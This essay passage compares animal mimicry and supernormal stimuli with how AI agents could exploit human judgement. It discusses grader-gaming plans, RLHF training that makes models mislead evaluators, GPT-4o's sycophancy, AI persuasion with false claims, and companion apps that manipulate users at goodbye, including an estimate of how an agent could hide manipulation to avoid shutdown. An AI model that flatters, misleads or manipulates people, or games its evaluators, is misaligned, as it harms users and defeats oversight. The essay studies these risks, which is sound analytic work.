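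The target's response also affects how common an exploit becomes. *Multimodal Plant–Animal Communication* notes that learned avoidance may limit how many deceptive plants an area can support. Using orchids as the example reintroduces survivorship bias, because about 87 per cent of known deceptive plant species are orchids.

### How many trials a search needs

If one in a million of the inputs a searcher can produce is an exploit, and the searcher picks inputs at random, the chance that *n* trials include at least one exploit is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ. The table gives this chance for several values of *n* and for searches in which exploits are more common.

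| Share of inputs that are exploits | Trials | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 99.996% |

A bird species that raises 10,000 chicks a year produces ten million in a thousand years, which is more trials than Tinbergen could have run. But most chicks closely resemble their parents, so the trials include far fewer than ten million different signals.

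A searcher can succeed with fewer trials if it starts with promising signals, as bronze-cuckoo chicks and *Portia* do by inheriting theirs. Their searches are more like those in the last two rows, where a searcher can make a lot of progress in a thousand trials.

Feedback on partial success helps even more. Suppose a signal has six features with ten possible settings each, and only one of the million combinations is a full exploit. If each correct setting raises the response a little, the searcher can test one feature at a time. It needs one trial for the starting signal and at most nine more for each feature, so at most 55 in total. If the target responds only when all six settings are right, the searcher learns nothing from near misses and has to search at random.

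Real targets fall between these extremes. Most features of Tinbergen's rod increased pecking on their own, whereas the tongue orchid's aldehydes did little without the acid. But the acid attracts wasps by itself, so an orchid lineage could have evolved it first.

A changing target makes both kinds of search harder, but it hinders random search more. The effect depends on how fast the search is relative to how often the target changes. Suppose that the target changes after every 1,000 trials, so that old exploits stop working and new ones are just as rare. A random searcher would still almost certainly find an exploit in ten million trials, but would lose it at the next change. On average, it would have a working exploit only about 0.05 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent if the target never changed. A guided searcher that needed at most 55 trials after each change would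 have one at least 94 per cent of the time.

The cuckoo finch has to mimic host eggs that keep changing. According to Folk, the eggs of both the parasite and its main host, a small songbird called the tawny-flanked prinia, became measurably more diverse in only forty years. Some prinias now lay olive-green eggs, which no cuckoo finch has yet matched. The right mutation may not have occurred, or the parasite may be unable to make that colour with the genes it has, and the lack of a match may not show which explanation is correct.

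### Why mimics stop short of a perfect copy

A search can also stop while better exploits are still within reach. Many harmless hoverflies look like wasps, so predators that avoid wasps may avoid them too. Some are excellent copies, but many are crude. Gilbert (2005), in *The Evolution of Imperfect Mimicry*, explains that this is a puzzle because selection should keep improving every poor mimic if a closer resemblance always gives a little more protection.

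The puzzle disappears if accuracy has drawbacks and the last improvements bring little benefit. In an invented example, let *a* be the accuracy of a mimic, from 0 to 1, and suppose that its protection is 1 − (1 − *a*)². Each step towards resembling the wasp then helps less than the one before. If the drawbacks of accuracy amount to 0.2*a*, the net benefit is greatest at *a* = 0.9, where the mimic already has 99 per cent of the possible protection. Perfecting the copy would add 0.01 to its protection and 0.02 to the drawbacks. Any such drawback, however small, would stop selection before a perfect copy, because the benefit of further improvement shrinks to zero as *a* approaches 1.

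There is little direct evidence of such disadvantages. Gilbert notes that the yellow pigment hoverflies probably use contains much more nitrogen than the black one, and nitrogen is often scarce in animals' diets. But accurate mimics have no more yellow than poor ones, only a better arrangement of it. Another suggestion is that an accurate pattern takes longer to develop in the pupa.

An animal's body shape does not always prevent it from closely mimicking another animal, either. *Morphological ant mimics* compared spiders and insects that look like ants. Spiders start from a less ant-like body, yet the best spider mimics were almost as accurate as the best insect mimics.

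There is better evidence that some predators tolerate imperfect mimics. In *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025) scanned real flies and wasps, calculated intermediate forms and printed them in coloured plastic. They could therefore test insects that do not exist, which partly avoids survivorship bias. They trained wild great tits near Cambridge using dishes that contained mealworms if marked with a fly and were empty if marked with a wasp. After about ten days of tests with intermediate forms, the birds opened dishes marked with mimics before those marked with wasps, even when the mimic was 75 per cent wasp.

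Invertebrate predators were easier to fool. After bad experiences with the printed wasp, praying mantises were as wary of a half-fly, half-wasp form as of the wasp itself. Crab spiders seemed to respond similarly, while jumping spiders needed a 75 per cent resemblance. A fly that mainly has to avoid mantises would therefore gain little by evolving to look more than half like a wasp.

The great tits may also have been choosier than birds usually are, because opening an empty dish wasted only a moment, whereas a real wasp can sting. In *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics*, Pike and Burman (2023) had human volunteers tell artificial "prey" from harmful look-alikes, with mistakes bringing either a mild electric shock or a harmless vibration. The results fitted the prediction that less accurate mimics can survive when mistakes hurt more.

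Predators may also never get enough practice to tell mimics from the species they copy. *Mimicry in motion and morphology* tested four explanations for imperfect mimicry in Australian ant mimics and found support for only one, that predators lack information because they must choose prey while still learning. Gilbert describes a Russian experiment that suggests how this could happen with hoverflies. When a model bird swooped at insects on flowers, most of the flies took off, but wasps and bees hardly ever reacted. A slow, inexperienced bird would therefore catch stinging insects disproportionately often, and might learn to avoid anything similar.

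Gilbert favoured another explanation, that a poor copy of one wasp may be a compromise between several. Taylor and colleagues tested this by making two kinds of wasp unrewarding. Forms between the two were no better protected than forms that differed just as much from one wasp but in the direction away from the other. This counts against the idea where the same predators meet both wasps, but it could still hold where different predators have learned to avoid different wasps.

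Exaggeration did not help in this experiment either. Forms that exaggerated one wasp's differences from the other got less protection as the exaggeration increased, unlike the gull's giant eggs, which did better than normal ones. But the researchers did not test whether birds would be especially wary of an insect that exaggerated the differences between a wasp and a fly.

A target may require a close match on one feature but not on another. In a further experiment by Taylor's team, domestic chicks hesitated longer before attacking flies with wasp-like colours. Size also had some effect, but shape and pattern mattered less, so a fly could gain more from matching a wasp's colours than from matching its shape.

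Prinias show the same indifference to the fine, dark scribbles that all their own eggs have and cuckoo finch eggs lack. Dixit, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Combined measures of mimetic fidelity explain imperfect mimicry*, found that a computer could usually tell the two species' eggs apart, and that a measure designed to capture the scribbles was the most useful for doing so. The researchers then painted scribbles on real cuckoo finch eggs and put them in prinia nests. The prinias rejected 65 per cent of these eggs, compared with 57 per cent of eggs painted with blotches and 62 per cent of those painted with water.

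The experiment found no sign of a benefit from scribbles, though with only 13 to 17 eggs in each group it could have missed a moderate one. The prinias still rejected most of the eggs, so they must have noticed other differences. If they do ignore scribbles, a cuckoo finch that laid scribbled eggs would raise no more young than one that didn't, so selection could not favour scribbles.

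## What the cases imply about capable AI agents

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks by choosing one action after another. A cuckoo finch lineage gets feedback on its eggs only through which chicks survive, but an AI agent can read published psychology research, talk to thousands of people at once and test messages on models of those people. For an agent, V is how favourably people judge what it says or does, and U is how good that is by the standard their judgement should track. When a reader rates an answer highly because it sounds expert, V is the rating and U depends on whether the answer is right.

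### The argument for easy reach

Several writers on AI risk suspect that a capable agent could easily find exploits of human judgement. Their claims fit together as an argument with three premises:

1. Human judgement has exploits.
2. Searchers much weaker than a capable AI agent have found some of them, despite physical limits on what they could produce.
3. A capable agent searches better than they did.

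The conclusion is that such an agent will find more exploits, and stronger ones.

In a 2018 essay and the discussion below it, the computer scientist Wei Dai defended the premise that exploits exist. Machine-learning systems fail on altered inputs and in unfamiliar conditions, and Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be different. Dai had previously thought of human errors as something like rare software bugs, but the comparison with machine learning suggested that people judge sensibly only in a small region of possible situations and badly outside it. Dai's examples include stronger versions of video-game addiction and moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. An AI system might produce either by accident, because a sincere attempt to find out what people want most is also a search for things they overrate.

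Dai also argued that manipulation is easier than defence, because a manipulator can check whether the target has adopted a belief and so has a clear measure of success to optimise. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a good measure of that.

*Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023) explicitly links adversarial examples to supernormal stimuli. Sohl-Dickstein fears that a program could use a record of someone's online behaviour to generate "manipulative superstimuli" for that person in live video, speech and text. He worked on the experiment in which barely visible changes made an omelette look slightly more like a cat. Those changes had only a small effect on people's choices, so the experiment is much better evidence that exploits exist than that they are strong.

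Zack Davis's essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* is about machine judges and does not mention supernormal stimuli, but it describes an experiment showing that a judge with a good record can still be fooled. Researchers trained a network on two spheres, one inside the other in a high-dimensional space, to tell which sphere a point lay on. The network made no errors on ten million points, but its boundary between the spheres was in the wrong place in most directions. It would therefore misclassify some points on the spheres, and a search for errors could find them. People who are rarely fooled in ordinary life could have similar weaknesses, although the experiment cannot show that they do.

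Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use supernormal stimuli in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to illustrate how training could give an AI unexpected preferences, not how easily an AI could fool people. Liu (2025), in *I Ate Bear Fat to Prove a Point*, recounts a passage about aliens who know which nutrients early humans needed. The aliens could predict that people would like something fatty, sweet and salty, but bear fat with honey and salt fits that description better than ice cream does. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) includes a similar comparison with the sweetener sucralose. In both examples, the person eating corresponds to the AI system.

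The ice cream example matters less for search, because a searcher that can test candidates does not have to predict which is best. A rough theory may also be enough to find a good candidate. Liu, for example, ate the bear fat with honey and salt and found it surprisingly good.

Yudkowsky and Soares come closer to the argument for easy reach when they discuss an AI trained to make people express approval. In AI Frontiers' summary, such an AI might gain more power than it had in training and discover that drugging people is the best way to make them express happiness. This would change the judge as well as the judge's input. According to Lawfare's review, their book leaves open whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

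### Acting through a screen

One reply is that an AI agent cannot set the signals in a person's nerves directly, as a programmer can set the pixels in an image. It has to act through the physical world, and a person reading its message can also see their surroundings, remember past events and walk away.

But people often see an agent's work only on a screen, and the agent chooses nearly everything that appears there. A 100-word message drawn from a vocabulary of a thousand words can take 10³⁰⁰ forms. Almost all are gibberish, but a fluent agent can skip those. It can also choose which facts to mention, which sources to quote and when to send the message.

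Tight constraints do not always prevent a strong exploit either. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a program trained to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any person. The attacker could influence KataGo only by making legal moves on its own turns. It was trained with less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, yet it won 97 per cent of its games against a superhuman version. Its strategy also transferred to two other Go programs. However, the attacker could play unlimited practice games against a copy of its target, which nobody can do when the target is a person.

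In 2020 Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan made a comparable attack on people. Volunteers repeatedly chose between two options on a screen, and a program decided when each option would give a reward. The program had to assign the same total number of rewards to both options. The researchers trained one neural network to imitate how people had chosen in earlier games, then trained a second to assign rewards in a way that steered the imitation towards a target option. When the second network assigned the rewards for real people, they chose the target option about 70 per cent of the time.

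The network controlled only the timing of the rewards, so a searcher evidently does not need wide control to influence people. An exploit found on a surrogate can also transfer to them. But the volunteers hardly cared about the choice and had no reason to suspect an opponent. People deciding whether to trust an agent with their money would probably be harder to steer.

### How much small errors matter

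Most known exploits of human judgement are small or confined to one task. The Müller-Lyer figure, for example, makes people misjudge the length of a line but doesn't affect how they judge a contract. According to a comment on *Optical Illusions are Out of Distribution Errors*, most illusions are easy to catch, but some of the inputs that fool machines are much harder to detect.

These limits partly reflect how little effort has gone into the search, so the known exploits are a lower bound on what is possible. That weakens the reply but does not show that much stronger exploits exist, since further search could also find little.

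Small effects can still add up if an agent repeats them. Suppose a committee makes 100 separate decisions, each equally likely to go either way. The chance that more than half go the agent's way is 46 per cent. If the agent can raise its chance on each decision from 50 to 60 per cent, the chance of winning more than half becomes 97 per cent. No single decision would look suspicious. The calculation assumes that the committee does not notice the pattern, but a record of all 100 decisions would make the pattern fairly easy to see.

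### Slow feedback and false starts

An agent that has to hide what it is doing can run few trials on real people. It has to wait for them to respond, and a failed attempt may put them on guard, as a bad signal can alarm *Portia*'s prey. If each attempt at manipulation had a 1 per cent chance of causing a complaint that led the operators to shut the agent down, the chance of a shutdown would be 63 per cent after 100 attempts and more than 99 per cent after 500.

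A search that nobody objects to faces no such limit. Companies routinely test versions of a product on large numbers of users and keep the one that people use more. *We are already in a persuasion-transformed world and must take precautions* argues that any evolved mind has exploits, and that people began to find the human ones in earnest only when sensors and social media recorded the behaviour of millions for hours a day. The essay explains well why feedback has become easy to collect, but recording what people do does not by itself show how to change it.

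An agent can also practise on a surrogate. The FAR.AI essay suggests that people may have adversarial examples too, which are harder to find because experiments on people are expensive and the brain is a black box. Better surrogates would remove much of that expense. The essay also separates an attacker's incentive to exploit a judge from its ability, which depends partly on whether the attacker has only a general idea of how the judge works, can query the judge, or has its complete code. No agent has anything like the code of a human brain, but some may have large records of what people have approved.

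Research on safer machine judges may improve these surrogates, because a judge that makes human-like errors is a better tool for fooling people. The images that Gaziv's team made with robust networks worked well on people. Davis takes the same images as a hopeful sign, because the networks' errors had become more like human ones. In 2018, Yudkowsky predicted that networks would keep hidden weaknesses that a powerful intelligence could find, while Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, expected enough data and larger networks to remove most of them. Davis thinks the images support Christiano's view.

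### Taking time, measuring and asking others

Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, told Dai that the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it seemed. People can reason explicitly and know something about the limits of their knowledge, so they should often notice when a situation is strange. Explicit reasoning has also worked in settings very unlike the ones humans evolved in, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to the ones they were trained on. Shah expected quick, intuitive value judgements to be badly wrong in unfamiliar conditions, but was less sure that careful ones would be.

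Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but pointed out that both can be wrong in the same direction, as when someone reasons towards a conclusion they already want. Dai suggested that other people have already defeated this safeguard in members of cults and believers in conspiracy theories, and doubted that it would withstand a stronger search for ways to defeat it.

Consulting other people helps most when they make different mistakes. If three independent advisers each have a one in five chance of believing a false claim, all three will believe it only once in 125 times. But asking two more people adds nothing if everyone would believe the claim for the same reason. Measurement avoids this problem, provided the agent didn't supply the data. A manager can run an agent's program on fresh data, but can't test a ten-year plan this way.

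Checking also takes time, and people hand work to agents largely to save time. Someone who can check only one answer in fifty will probably catch the errors in that answer but will miss those in the other 49. The chance of a check may still deter an agent that tries to avoid detection.

### Two children and their mother

Even if exploits are easy to find, an agent may have no reason to look for them. In 2022, Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argued that the danger depends heavily on whether an agent aims at good results or at a good evaluation. They criticised designs in which an "actor" proposes plans and aims to get the highest possible score from a "grader".

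In their example, a mother whose child is getting into trouble at school could make him care either about working hard and behaving well or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. At first both versions of the boy study and behave, and she relaxes.

Then the boy who cares about her evaluation gets a little cleverer. He notices that she has a crush on his gym teacher and rates plans slightly higher if they keep him near the teacher, so he puts less effort into schoolwork. Much later, he works out in detail how she judges. Most plans score an 8 or a 9 in his model of her, but a plan in which he scribbles strange symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees scores 10 million. The boy who cares about the work itself does not look for plans like this, however clever he becomes.

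Turner and Baker connect the problem to the optimiser's curse: the more options someone compares, the more likely the highest-rated one owes its rating to an error. The harm depends on how the errors are distributed. In an invented example, the true values of plans and the grader's errors both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest-scoring plan among these plans has a true value of half its score. The example also includes one exploit per million plans, which has an enormous score and no value.

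| Plans compared | Score of the best ordinary plan | Its true value | Chance of including an exploit | Average true value of the plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.0003% | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.1% | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 63% | 1.3 |

If an evaluator makes only ordinary errors, comparing a million plans gives a better result than comparing a thousand. Rare exploits reverse this. The optimizer's curse poses little risk to a person choosing among three projects, as Turner and Baker agree, but an agent that searches an enormous number of plans for the highest score may do worse by searching harder.

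Turner and Baker argue that developers can't rely on improving the grader whenever they improve the actor. Judging a plan is usually easier than inventing it, but they say this stops being true when the actor knows how the grader works and designs plans to fool it. Turner's personal estimates were about 95 per cent confidence that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90 per cent even if the grader is somewhat smarter.

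Another objection is that the argument is too broad, because some graders offer nothing to exploit. One example is a grader that gives one point for sitting in a particular chair and chewing gum in a particular way, and zero for everything else. Turner accepted this and limited the claim to graders that must recognise good plans people could not have specified themselves. The narrower claim still covers most of the work anyone would want a very capable agent for.

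Some readers doubted that the boy who cares about the work could exist, so Turner described the boy's first morning at school in detail. The boy predicts that his friends' talk about a video game will distract him in mathematics, so he makes an excuse and walks away. He does this to learn more, without asking how anyone would rate the decision. The story makes the motive plausible but does not explain how to train an AI to have it. If the mother can reward only what she sees, both boys earn the same rewards as long as they behave alike.

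Turner and Baker explicitly limit their argument to what a trained agent is trying to do, and exclude the use of scores in training. But training is also a search, and like natural selection it can produce exploits that the agent never aimed for. Selection produced a cuckoo call that exploits reed warblers without the cuckoo lineage aiming at anything. Similarly, an AI that does not aim for high ratings could pick up a misleading habit because raters happened to reward it. Avoiding agents that aim at evaluations would therefore prevent deliberate searches for exploits, but would not remove exploits that training had already found. Someone else could also fool such an agent, as Turner acknowledges.

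### Training on human approval

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The reward model then stands in for the human judges, and training adjusts the language model until its answers score highly on the reward model.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF teaches models to be right or only to seem right, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Volunteers judged computer programs and answers to questions about long texts, usually with 3 to 10 minutes for each. The researchers already knew which were correct. RLHF made the models better at convincing the volunteers, but not at the tasks. The rate at which volunteers accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the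 programs.

The experiment seemed to show that training had found ways to exploit human judgement that nobody had asked for. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in its code. For instance, the software cut off long inputs, including about 35 per cent of the programming prompts. A model given only part of a problem has little chance of learning to solve it, so becoming more persuasive may be the only way left to raise its score.

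Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the question-answering experiment. When they used a newer model and made the set-up slightly more realistic, the misleading behaviour disappeared, although the model still learned little that was useful. When they also fixed the main bugs, RLHF appeared to greatly improve the model's accuracy. A comment in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* disputes Wen's argument that the original set-up was realistic.

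The critics do not question the claim that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their result suggests that this incentive matters less when a model can find the right answer, because being right is often the easiest way to convince a judge. When the model cannot find it, only exploits can raise the score. The greatest risk would then come from tasks that are too hard for the model and tasks where judges cannot recognise a right answer.

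The clearest case outside a laboratory came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and praising obviously bad ideas. *AI friends too cheap to meter* attributes this to training that pursued users' thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI thought that several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the signal that previously held sycophancy in check. Some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the automatic tests looked good and trial users seemed to like it. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days.

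This episode supports the premise that even a weak searcher can find exploits, since the training process arrived at flattery without any planning. It also supports the reply that failed attempts alert people, because users quickly noticed the flattery and mocked it. But the flattery they noticed was extreme, and a model that flattered users slightly less might have kept its high ratings without drawing complaints.

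Myra Cheng and colleagues found evidence for that in late 2025. Eleven AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or harming someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. If U is the quality of the advice, V rose while U probably fell. But the experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether their relationships suffered.

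### Experiments on persuasion

In December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. In one method, a model wrote several replies at each turn, and a reward model trained on earlier conversations selected the one it scored as most persuasive. The method raised persuasion by an average of about 2.3 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. It also made a small model that anyone can download about as persuasive as the standard GPT-4o.

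The most persuasive combination of methods moved opinions by about 16 points, a large shift for a conversation of roughly ten minutes. This is good evidence that practising on a surrogate improves a search for persuasive messages, but weaker evidence of exploits. The models persuaded mainly by filling their replies with facts and evidence, and good judgement normally requires changing one's mind in response to evidence. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, and around 30 per cent of their factual claims were wrong in the most persuasive combination.

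A quiz makes it easier to separate persuasion from exploitation, because the answers are known. In 2025 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people to answer questions correctly while a paid human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for a right or a wrong answer in a live chat. Claude reduced people's accuracy by about 15 percentage points when it argued for wrong answers, while the human persuaders reduced it by about 8. Claude was also better at steering people towards right answers. The result supports the premise that a capable agent is better than people at searching, at least for arguments. But the quiz takers could not look anything up or ask a friend, so they lacked the defences that the replies rely on.

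It is less clear how much an agent gains from knowing about its target. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and politics, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81 per cent higher than in debates between people. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage. But in Hackenburg's much larger experiments, personalisation added less than one point.

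Neither experiment tested an assistant that had learned about one person over a year. *AI Companion Piece* (2025) quotes the policy researcher Miranda Bogen, who argues that systems that remember personal details create new kinds of risk, which safety rules focused on a model's own capabilities do not address. A long memory would let an agent learn from many attempts to influence one person, spread over ordinary conversations in which the person would seldom notice a failed attempt.

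### Companions that discourage goodbyes

Some companion apps already use crude exploits. In 2025 Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on the six most downloaded apps and found that roughly four in ten drew a manipulative reply, such as an appeal to guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The absolute increase was less dramatic than that multiple suggests, because people do almost nothing after the ordinary farewell used for comparison.

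People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made them more likely to feel manipulated and to say they would leave the app. This supports the reply that exploits provoke resistance, but a company that measures only conversation length would count the tactics as a success.

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues tested a subtler kind of influence, that of a language model that seeks a relationship with its user, in trials with 3,532 people published in December 2025. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship more or less strongly, then had some people talk to it repeatedly over four weeks. People found the relationship-seeking models appealing at first but less so over time, even as they grew more attached to them and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A month of use brought no detectable benefit to their mental or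 social health.

This resembles a supernormal stimulus more closely than a manipulative farewell does, because people wanted more of something that they enjoyed less and that did them no measurable good. The effect also had a limit, as it did with the knitting needles shown to gull chicks. People found moderately relationship-seeking models the most appealing and became most attached to them, so making a model more relationship-seeking than that did not increase its appeal or people's attachment to it.

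The researchers could find that peak because they measured attachment and wellbeing as well as use. According to KQED, Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies relationships between people and machines at the MIT Media Lab, thinks developers should also judge AI models by how well people fare when they use them, and not only by how competent the models are or how happy they make people. In a four-week trial that Pataranutaporn helped run, 981 people used ChatGPT, and those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. The participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of resulting from it.
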